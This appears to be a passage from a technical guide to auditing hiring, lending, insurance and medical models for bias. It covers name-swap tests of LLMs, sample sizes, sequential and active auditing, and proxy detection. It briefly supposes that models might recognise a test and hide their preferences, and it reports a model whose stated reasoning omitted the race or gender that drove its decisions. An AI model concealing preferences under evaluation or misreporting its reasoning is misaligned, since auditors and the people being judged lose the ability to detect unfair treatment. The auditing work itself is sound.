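All five models ranked the four identical applications as ties every time. They may have done so only because the text was identical, since the instructions allowed ties and the models also tied every ranking in which the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Whether that is the reason or the models recognized the test and hid their preferences, such rankings give no information about race. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, Lukk found gaps even in obvious tests, but the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the requests also differed in other ways.

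An auditor should therefore submit the two halves of a pair in separate requests, as Gao and colleagues did, or hide the comparison in a ranking of applications that differ in quality. In such a ranking, each group must appear equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

### Why the two audits differ

The results of Gao and colleagues and of Vohra and Ravikiran are more similar than they appear. In both audits, most of the recent models that showed any preference in hiring slightly favoured Black names. Morla and colleagues found something similar with an earlier test on the same kind of profiles. Wherever a group difference remained after statistical correction in their hiring tests, White men scored lowest, by a small margin.

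The choice of profiles may explain much of the remaining difference. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job-applicant combinations, and names changed the answer in 2% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model. Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve hiring profiles. Their estimate of the gap in yes-or-no decisions had a standard error of 0.17 points, which is very small for 2,400 requests and suggests that the answer depended almost entirely on the profile. Most of their applicants were probably clear acceptances or rejections.

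They also combined five models in each comparison, so a preference in one model could disappear in the average, whereas Gao and colleagues tested each model separately. The two audits also used different name lists and instructions. Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a hiring manager, while Vohra and Ravikiran gave it no role. Neither audit varied these choices one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

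### The newest résumé audits

Two audits from November 2026 show that results depend heavily on what the model is asked to produce. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each résumé, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions of the résumés got the higher average estimate, by 1% to 2.8%.

GPT-4o-mini was more likely to approve women in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but it estimated $899 less pay for the female versions when acting as an ordinary recruiter. These results don't conflict, because approval and pay are separate outputs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found the same combination in older models, which were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay. An auditor who tests only one of these outputs could report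 a bias for women or against them, depending on which one they choose.

The male and female versions in the main test by Keita and colleagues differed in name, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "people manager" for a woman and "technical lead" for a man. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers therefore swapped the name line and the descriptions separately. With the ordinary recruiter's instructions, a male name line raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 in three models and had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. The male descriptions raised it in all four models, and also raised the senior expert's estimates. Where the name line had a clear effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

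The other November audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames on 210 résumés. Four models showed no significant overall difference, but some individual scores differed sharply. One model gave 55 out of 100 to "Pooja Nadar" and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy" for the same résumé. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and others went in the opposite direction, so a single striking pair is weak evidence of bias.

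Roy and colleagues also found that yes-or-no answers can hide differences in how a model rates candidates. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted every version. If a model's answer doesn't change when a candidate loses three qualifications, finding no gap between names is weak evidence that it treats them equally. An auditor can check for this problem by including some pairs that differ in a real qualification.

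### What realistic context changes

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model could pass a simple test and fail a more realistic one. They told several models not to discriminate, and the racial gaps nearly disappeared when the hiring prompts were short and generic. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female applicants. In Mistral Small, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

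The effects were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details of the technology company Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. These models are old as of December 2026, so newer models may have gaps of different sizes, but an auditor should still test with the deployer's full prompt.

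An auditor who read only the models' explanations would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

### What a difference between names means

A matched pair shows that the change in text caused the change in the decision, but it doesn't show what the model inferred from the text. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. Names associated with Black Americans may also suggest a lower social class. When Morla and colleagues asked models what they inferred from the names in their test, the social class inferred varied with the race associated with the name. A gap could therefore be a response to class, or to how familiar the name is. An applicant who loses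 an interview because of a name is harmed either way, but a provider needs to know the reason to fix the model. Using several names of different apparent class within each racial group can help separate the effects of race and class.

Different signals of the same trait can also give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. Dialect and explicit statements often produced an average difference between Black and White users, while names and earlier conversations produced little or none. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, even the direction of the gap depended on the signal. The choice of signal changed the answers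 more than race did. Dialect changes the wording of the whole request, so part of its effect may have nothing to do with race.

For some traits, no single change makes sense. Suppose an auditor wants to compare applicants aged 30 and 60. If both have eight years of work experience, the older applicant has decades unaccounted for. If the auditor fills in those decades, the applicants no longer have the same experience. Race poses a subtler version of this problem, because it can affect where people live, which schools they attend and what opportunities they get. A test that changes only the name holds all of this fixed, so it measures how the model responds to a signal of race but leaves out any disadvantage already in the rest of the application. It also can't be used on tools that don't take a name as input, such as the pymetrics games.

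If a test finds no gap, that result applies only to the signals, profiles and instructions tested. Vohra and Ravikiran used names alone, gave brief instructions and switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible. A bank would need a new test if it gave the same model a customer's whole email correspondence and let it reason before deciding.

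## How many cases or queries an audit needs

An audit with too few cases can easily miss a serious gap between groups, while too many cases waste money or use up a limited number of queries. An auditor can estimate in advance how many cases are needed from three choices: the smallest gap worth detecting, the significance level (the accepted chance of a false alarm, usually 5%) and the power (the chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists, usually 80%).

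### The sample-size formula

To compare two selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The auditor needs about 1,560 cases per group (7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025) to tell 50% from 45%, and about 9,800 per group to tell 50% from 48%, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

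*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the formula to audits that allow some difference between groups. It replaces the gap between the groups' rates with the amount by which that gap exceeds the allowed difference. If the true rates are 50% and 43%, about 790 cases per group are enough to show that a gap exists, but showing that it is larger than 5 percentage points takes about 9,700 per group.

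Comparing error rates usually takes more cases than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the cases. To tell a true-positive rate of 80% from one of 75%, the auditor needs about 1,090 qualified people per group. At the base rates in the hiring table, finding that many takes about 2,200 applicants from group A and 4,400 from group B. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases for true-positive rates as for selection rates.

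The total sample is smallest when the auditor samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation, √[*p*(1 − *p*)], so equal groups are not always the most efficient choice. For selection rates of 50% and 10%, the most efficient ratio is five to three.

### Small and intersecting groups

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 decision records, 1,200 of them from Black applicants, and the selection rate for everyone else is 50%. Solving the same formula for the gap in selection rates gives the smallest gap the audit can detect with 80% power.

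| Group compared with the 8,800 others | Records | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 1,200 | 4 points |
| Black women | 600 | 6 points |
| Black women over 55 | 60 | 17 points |

An audit that seems large can provide very little information about people who belong to several minorities at once. Correcting for multiple comparisons further raises the smallest gap it can detect.

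*KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, estimated by simulation that the chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates was 73% with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. None of the study's own 78 subgroups had as many as 8,000 patients. Their median size was 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6%, so even rejecting all four would not be significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the lowest share of rejections that could count as evidence of bias for a group of any given size.

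*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends reporting such groups as unresolved, along with their raw gaps, confidence intervals and sizes. The auditor can then collect more data or merge similar groups, although merging can hide a gap just as pooling jobs does. If the auditor has reason to suspect harm, the paper advises using other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how the deployer makes decisions.

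### Violation, compliance or not enough evidence

An ordinary significance test has only two results, and neither shows that a model complies with a tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) uses three verdicts instead. The model passes if an equivalence test shows that the gap is within the tolerance, and fails if the whole confidence interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is that there is not enough evidence. The table applies this rule to four invented audits with a tolerance of 5 points.

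| Cases per group | Selection rates | Gap (90% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% and 42% | 8 points (6.8 to 9.2) | Yes | Violation |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) | Yes | Compliance |
| 1,000 | 50% and 44% | 6 points (2.3 to 9.7) | Yes | Not enough evidence |
| 200 | 50% and 46% | 4 points (−4.2 to 12.2) | No | Not enough evidence |

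The last audit found no significant difference, but its data are compatible with a gap of 12 points. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, a provider could pass almost any audit by supplying few records. In the second audit, by contrast, a significance test would flag a gap that the standard allows.

Showing compliance can take more cases than detecting a violation. If the groups have equal selection rates near 50%, the auditor needs about 1,700 cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. If the true gap is 3 points, the auditor needs about 7,700. If it is exactly 5 points, the audit will almost always be inconclusive, however many cases the auditor collects.

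Huang and Hooker applied their rule to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for one standard driver, and all 34 failed. Quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority postcodes than in white postcodes with comparable risk, though the insurance industry has disputed the measure of risk. The usual formula for the standard error was wrong by a factor of up to 2.6 in either direction, because it assumes random variation in prices, while a pricing model normally gives the same quote every time for the same profile. Price auditors should therefore use a robust standard error and estimate the variance from a pilot sample.

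Whether a false accusation or a missed problem is worse depends on the purpose of the audit. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, treat a false accusation as worse when certifying a violation and a missed problem as worse when screening. They certify a violation only if the lower confidence limit is above the tolerance. Their screening tests raise an alarm more readily near the tolerance and so produce more false alarms. A regulator could use a screening test to choose which providers to investigate, but should not fine anyone on that result alone.

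### Stopping early without inflating false alarms

All these numbers assume that the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. If there is no gap, and the auditor instead runs a 5% test after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. Each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to reach significance, and stopping prevents later data from correcting it. Collecting more data because the first result was inconclusive, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their hiring rankings, can also raise the error rate.

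Sequential tests allow repeated checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains one type as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that there is no difference between two groups. In each round, the auditor draws one random applicant from each group and stakes a fifth of the money on group A. The money grows by 20% if the model selects only the applicant from A, shrinks by 20% if it selects only the one from B, and otherwise stays the same.

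If the selection rates are equal, the bets are fair, so the money has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks. The stopping rule in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) follows from this. The auditor multiplies the evidence from each round and rejects the claim once the product reaches 1 divided by the accepted error rate.

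If the model selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the money typically reaches $20 after about 100 rounds. A fixed test with 80% power would need about 94 cases per group, but the auditor would have to guess the gap beforehand. With bets, a larger gap ends the audit sooner. But an auditor who stakes 90% of the money each round would lose money in the long run, even with this gap.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) recommends these tests when waiting for a fixed sample could do harm, as in audits of healthcare models. They also suit monitoring live decisions.

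### A sequential audit with three verdicts

Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, developed a sequential test that can find either a violation or compliance. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the available cases and submit the next one to the model.
2. Find the pair of group rates that best explains all the answers so far, first among pairs with a gap of at most 5 points and then among pairs with a larger gap.
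3. Divide the probability of the answers under the second pair by their probability under the first.
4. Declare a violation if this ratio reaches 16, and compliance if it falls to about 0.21. Otherwise continue, and report an inconclusive result if the cases or the budget of 4,000 queries run out.

They tested this on neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing men and women in two datasets, Adult and a Californian census survey. They also tried versions that use the model's scores or its logits, which are the raw values it calculates the scores from. The table gives the average number of queries over 20 runs for one network per dataset.

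| Measure and dataset | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits | Runs with the correct verdict, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, Adult | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 | 100% |
| Selection rate, California | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 | 75% |
| True-positive rate, California | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (mostly inconclusive) | 70% |
| True-positive rate, Adult | 7.5 points | 2,751 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,757 (mostly inconclusive) | 2,512 (mostly inconclusive) | 20% |

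The test finishes quickly when the gap is far above the tolerance, but often fails to finish when the gap is close to it. For the networks in the table, every run either reached the correct verdict or was inconclusive. On another network, the test wrongly declared a violation in 2 of 20 runs, although the true-positive gap was under 1 point.

A fixed test that used the full budget gave the correct verdict at least 95% of the time. That comparison is unfair for true-positive rates in the Adult data, because only 3,362 suitable cases existed and the fixed test used all of them, the same data that defined the correct answer.

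Using scores can reduce the number of queries needed, because scores show differences that yes-or-no decisions don't. But the version that uses scores tests a different claim, because it compares average scores rather than selection rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half scores 1.0. Both groups average 0.6, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the model selects all of group A and only half of group B.

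Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping limits from a simpler test and do not claim that the limits guarantee a particular error rate. An auditor who needs such a guarantee should use a betting test.

### Choosing the next query

So far the auditor has drawn cases at random. With query access, the auditor can instead choose each query for what it would reveal, which is called active auditing. Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above some income, but not what that income is. The auditor ranks 1,000 applicants by income and submits the one in the middle. If the lender approves that person, the cut-off must be lower, which rules out half of the possibilities. Repeating this with the remaining applicants finds the cut-off within ten queries. The auditor then knows the decision for all 1,000 applicants and the exact gap in approval rates between any two groups of them.

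Ten queries are enough only if the lender decides by a single income cut-off. If it also considers employment history, the ten answers could give a precise but wrong result.

### BAFA and its two case studies

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, apply this idea to language models with a method called BAFA. The auditor trains smaller models, called surrogates, to imitate the black box. BAFA measures the gap between groups in AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

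1. Start with a pool of texts whose group and correct label are known, and query one text from each combination of group and label.
2. Train two surrogates to match the black box's scores on the queried texts. Push one towards the largest possible AUC gap and the other towards the smallest.
3. Take the range between these two gaps as the remaining uncertainty, and its midpoint as the estimate.
4. Query the 16 texts on which the surrogates disagree most, with weights that keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the whole pool.
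5. Repeat until the range is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

In the first case study, the black box was a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately biased against comments about Black people. Its AUC gap was about 0.14. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged from short biographies whether someone was a professor, and the gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. Each pool had about 50,000 texts.

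| | Hate speech | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Queries until the average error fell below 0.02: BAFA | 144 | 340 |
| Same surrogates, but with randomly chosen queries | 457 | 512 |
| Random sampling within groups, without surrogates | 5,956 | 1,748 |
| How often BAFA's range contained the true gap | 95% | 33% |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than random sampling in the first study and 5 times fewer in the second. The factor of 41 is uncertain because the 95% interval for the 5,956 queries runs from 1,268 to 7,652. Most of the saving comes from the surrogates, since they greatly reduced the queries needed even when the auditor chose the texts at random.

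The biography results are weaker than they look, partly because an error of 0.02 may be nearly as large as the gap being measured. The researchers also counted queries until the estimate was close to the true gap, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The auditor would have to rely on BAFA's range, which missed the true gap two times out of three in this study, though usually by less than 0.02. Hartmann and colleagues attribute the misses to the mismatch between GPT-4.1-mini and the much smaller surrogates, and warn against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases.

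### Several groups at once

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) presents a method for estimating the largest gap in selection rates between any two of several groups. Each query contains one person from every group, and the answer shows only how the model's decisions for them differ. The auditor starts with a set of candidate patterns of differences and draws combinations of people at random. The auditor submits a combination only if the remaining candidates predict different answers for it, then discards every candidate that predicted wrongly. The auditor can use any candidate left at the end to estimate the gap.

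On three standard datasets, including COMPAS, the new method was generally much more accurate after 1,000 queries than direct estimation from random samples. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes gave an error of essentially zero, but only when the true model was on a limited list of candidates. The new method reveals fewer individual decisions, which may make providers more willing to allow it. But with ordinary query access, comparing four groups takes four queries, so an audit may need more queries than reported.

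If the candidates are so flexible that, for every combination of people, one of them differs from the others only on that combination, the auditor can never safely skip any combination. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing queries has no advantage over random sampling when the number of such combinations is unlimited.

### When random sampling is the better choice

Random sampling is safer when the auditor has little reason to think a surrogate resembles the black box. In the biography study, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. Each run also took about 4 to 6 hours on a graphics processor, so BAFA makes little sense if queries are cheap.

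Random sampling is also better when the auditor has several measures to report. Queries chosen to estimate the AUC gap between men and women are not a representative sample, so the auditor can't simply use them to calculate selection rates by age. A single random sample can be used to estimate every measure, including any requested later, as long as each group is large enough.

In court, an auditor who used random sampling can explain the result with one formula, and the other side's expert can repeat the calculation. An auditor who used BAFA would also have to defend the choice of surrogate, its training and the rule for selecting queries. If queries are so expensive that active auditing is the only option, the auditor should set aside some queries for a random sample and check the surrogate's predictions against it.

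## Testing whether a model relies on proxies

An efficient set of queries does not help if the auditor changes the wrong input. A lender's model may never receive a name or any other obvious signal of race, but a postcode can still act as a proxy for race.

### Capacity, use and justification

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well someone could infer the protected attribute from an input, from proxy use, which is how much that input affects the model's output. In a city where ethnic groups live in separate districts, a postcode has the capacity to reveal ethnicity, but a model that gives postcodes no weight isn't using it. If every district has the same ethnic mix, a model can rely heavily on postcodes without using them as a proxy for ethnicity.

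A model can also use an input that reveals race without using it as a proxy for race. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that lends only in two suburban postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. The bank's decisions depend on postcode, which is a clue to an applicant's race, but knowing only whether an applicant lives in an approved postcode doesn't help predict their race.

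A deployer may have a legitimate reason for using a proxy. As Weerts and colleagues read EU law, deployers generally can't justify using an input that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, but may be able to justify one with a looser link. In a 1990 British case, a council gave free swimming pool entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule didn't mention sex, but only men aged 60 to 64 lost out, so it was direct discrimination. Most US scholars have assumed that leaving out the protected attribute is enough to avoid the US equivalent of direct discrimination, unless someone chose the other inputs to disadvantage a group.

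### Why deleting the attribute can change nothing

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%, and it can estimate that chance with or without using the applicant's group.

| | Group A, North | Group B, North | Group A, South | Group B, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
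| Share who repay (the estimate from postcode and group) | 90% | 84% | 76% | 70% |
| Estimate from postcode alone | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Decision with either estimate | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

Deleting the group field changes no decision because the postcode already separates the applicants. Either way, the lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.25. The postcode has high capacity as a proxy, since it predicts an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time. The model also clearly uses it, because changing an applicant's recorded postcode from South to North turns a refusal into an approval.

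The postcode also contains information about repayment, since within each group the repayment rate is 14 percentage points higher in the North. The estimates from postcode alone differ by 17.6 points, and the extra 3.6 points arise only because the postcode now stands in for the group. Deleting the postcode as well would give everyone the same estimate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that removing the inputs that reveal a group often removes information relevant to the decision.

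### Predicting the protected attribute

An auditor can measure the inputs' capacity to act as proxies by training a separate model to predict the protected attribute from them, using records in which the attribute is known. Weerts and colleagues suggest a model of the same type as the one under audit, because a simpler one may miss combinations of inputs that reveal the attribute. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance at the school nor age reveals much about sex on its own, but together they can identify former pupils who must be male.

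An average measure can miss a proxy that reveals group membership for only some people. In the Adult income dataset, the association between sex and family role is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore looks for the single value or range of an input in which the group's share is highest. A fixed cut-off for that share would be unfair to small groups. To reach 95%, a value must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group is half the population, but 614 times as common if it is 3%. Sharma fixes this multiple, *B*, and calculates the cut-off from the group's share of the population, π:

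cut-off = *B*π ÷ (1 − π + *B*π)

With *B* = 19, the cut-off is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller. If the auditor has only inferred group membership, the cut-off should be lower, because uncertain labels move every share towards the average. Small categories can also look revealing by chance. In the Adult data, all 23 people from Laos are in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but 23 people are too few to prove much. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, leaves the choice of *B* to the organisation running the test. An outside auditor should set it in advance, since a lender could otherwise choose a value that lets an input it wants to keep pass the test.

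The auditor can also try to predict the group from the model's scores. If this works, the scores contain information about the group, but that doesn't prove the model relies on a proxy, because any accurate model will reproduce a real difference in outcomes. If it fails, the model may still rely on one. Suppose, in a variant of another example from Datta and colleagues, that a bank offers loans to keen customers in mostly white postcodes and to uninterested customers in mostly Black ones. If half the customers in each place are keen, both groups get offers at the same rate, even though the bank is using postcode as a proxy for race to decide who gets a loan they want.

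### Changing an input and everything linked to it

An auditor with query access can test whether a model uses a suspect input by changing that input and holding the rest fixed. With a set of records, the auditor can shuffle the input, reassigning its values among people at random, and count how many outputs change.

Shuffling an input's values between people creates unrealistic records. In the Adult data, shuffling family roles would produce about 6,500 records of women listed as husbands, where the real data contain one. The model had almost no such records to learn from in training, so its answers may be erratic and may exaggerate or hide the input's real effect. An auditor can reduce this problem by swapping values only between people who are otherwise similar.

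Shuffling also fails when several inputs carry the same information. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with artificial data in which input B is twice input A. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, was trained on this data and used only A, so shuffling B changed none of its predictions. If B had been the protected attribute, the tree would have passed the test despite relying on the same information through A.

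Their alternative removes the attribute's information from all the other inputs and leaves the model as it is. For sex, it works roughly as follows:

1. Take decision records that include each person's sex.
2. For each numerical input, find each person's rank among people of the same sex.
3. Replace the person's value with the midpoint between the men's and women's values at that rank. If the 90th percentile of experience is 14 years for men and 10 for women, people at that rank all get 12.
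4. Submit the altered records and count the changed predictions, or measure the loss of accuracy if labels exist.

In the artificial data, this method gave A, B and C almost the same influence. On the Adult data, shuffling sex alone changed essentially none of a decision tree's predictions, while removing sex from every input changed 13% of them. Removing race from every input changed 8%.

This figure measures how much the output depends on information related to sex, including information that a deployer could justify using. The method can also miss combinations of inputs, because it alters one input at a time. In the earlier example, even if equal shares of men and women attended the school and their ages are similar, school and age together could still reveal which former pupils are men in the altered records. A large effect is therefore better evidence that the output depends on such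 information than a small effect is that it doesn't. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) presents a later method that estimates indirect influence for individuals as well as for the whole dataset, and identifies which proxies are responsible.

### Fitting a readable copy

An auditor can also train a surrogate that is simple enough to read. To explain the black box, this surrogate must produce the same outputs for the same reasons, whereas the surrogates in BAFA only had to match the outputs.

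Adler and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the predictions of a support vector machine, a kind of model that is hard to read, trained on the same artificial data. The tree reproduced all the machine's predictions on the training data with one question about A. But shuffling B or C changed more than a tenth of the machine's predictions, so it also used those inputs. An auditor who read only the tree would have concluded that B and C didn't matter.

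The same thing can happen with a loan model. If postcode and college are closely related, the surrogate may include only the college while the lender's model uses the postcode. The auditor can check this by submitting applications in which the two conflict. Unusual combinations are useful because the auditor wants to know which inputs the model responds to, not how many real applicants are affected.

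### Comparing people who are alike

Regulators often want to know whether outcomes still differ between groups after adjusting for legitimate factors. In the audit of Illinois car insurers, Huang and Hooker adjusted mainly for insurers' average losses in each postcode. Premiums were 35.5% higher in mostly minority postcodes, while average losses were only 11.6% higher.

This adjustment can hide a disparity if the accepted factor is itself a proxy. In the loan example, the unadjusted gap is 60 percentage points, but an auditor who compares applicants from the same postcode finds no gap, because the lender approves everyone in the North and refuses everyone in the South.

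Huang and Hooker therefore tested whether the loss figure was partly standing in for race. They fitted each insurer's prices to the loss figure with and without an indicator for mostly minority postcodes, and flagged the insurer if adding the indicator changed the loss figure's coefficient by more than 10%. They flagged 16 of the 34 insurers, with changes of 10.2% to 22.2%. The usual formula would have flagged none, because it treats the two fits as independent although both use the same prices. Huang and Hooker chose the 10% limit themselves, and they present the results as an illustration because the data describe postcodes, not individual customers, and the race indicator comes from census figures.

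The test can also miss the simplest kind of proxy use. In the loan example, the lender's scores depend only on postcode, so fitting them to postcode gives a difference of 17.6 points whether or not the auditor adds the group. Fitting the actual repayments gives 17.6 points without the group and 14 with it, which is 20% less. An auditor who has labels should therefore run the test on outcomes as well as on the model's outputs.

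### What outside access loses

Datta and colleagues examine the program itself. Their method breaks it into parts and measures how strongly each part's result is associated with the protected attribute, and how often the final decision would change if that result came from a randomly chosen person instead. It flags parts that score high on both measures, and a human judges whether their use is justified.

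In a decision tree trained on the Adult data without sex as an input, the method traced the problem to the first question, about family role. The researchers could then repair the tree by simplifying one branch and leaving most of the rest unchanged. An outside auditor could show that family role affects the decisions, but not where in the tree this happens.

They also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on inputs and outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once. For example, the definition should count a model that replaces race with a perfect predictor of race, and it should ignore inputs that have no effect. The requirements can't all be met because a program can work out race in one step and cancel its effect in another. In a related result, *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) shows that wherever a proxy exists, it is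 possible to build two equivalent decision processes, one of which counts as biased.

If two programs make the same decision about every possible applicant, neither treats anyone worse than the other does. Without the code, an outside auditor mainly loses evidence of how the program reaches its decisions, which matters for repairing it and sometimes for legal claims. One of the paper's examples also overstates the need for the code. In a promotion rule for New Haven firefighters, the outcomes for lieutenants and for captains were each more strongly associated with race than the outcomes of the rule as a whole. An auditor with decision records could have found this by testing the two ranks separately, although the paper reports that it could not have been found without looking into the model.

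Even with access to the program, the method can miss many weak proxies that add up to a strong one, and a provider could rewrite the program to evade it. The researchers built it for decision trees, linear models and similar types, and say that deep neural networks will probably need new techniques.

### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that medical scans contain a strong proxy for race, which doctors had not expected. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally can't do. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and using a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65.

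The signal was spread throughout the image, and one-ninth of an X-ray was usually enough. The researchers also hid the regions highlighted by saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect a model's output most. The AUC dropped but was still at least 0.67, so the highlighted regions did not contain all the relevant information. Weerts and colleagues also point out that a saliency map highlighting someone's face doesn't show whether the model is responding to skin colour or to something else there.

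Researchers disagree about what models use to predict race from medical scans. Gichoya and colleagues ruled out several explanations individually but accepted that a mixture of features might account for part of the result. In heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted race less accurately, transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological cues. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

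All of this is evidence that models can use proxies. To look for signs that a model does, Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a model to detect disease from chest X-rays, froze its internal features and tried to predict race from them. The AUC was only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC for race at a second hospital from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. They also cite an earlier finding by Glocker and colleagues that disease models encoded race about as much as a model trained on general photographs, which suggests that racial shortcuts played little or no part in diagnosis. But this kind of test requires access to the model's internal features, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

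An outside auditor can compare the model's outputs across groups instead. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) did this for 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. At either hospital, no model was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one racial group than in another. But when all groups shared one decision threshold, false-positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

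This pattern arises when one group's scores are higher overall, so more of its healthy patients fall above the threshold. The models may be using race, or the patients may differ in other ways that affect the scores, and the study didn't test which. It did test the hospitals separately, because all 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from one hospital and a racial gap in the pooled data could therefore be a gap between hospitals.

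### Marks of the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise where a scan was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. The researchers then trained a pneumonia model on images from both hospitals.

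| Test | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |
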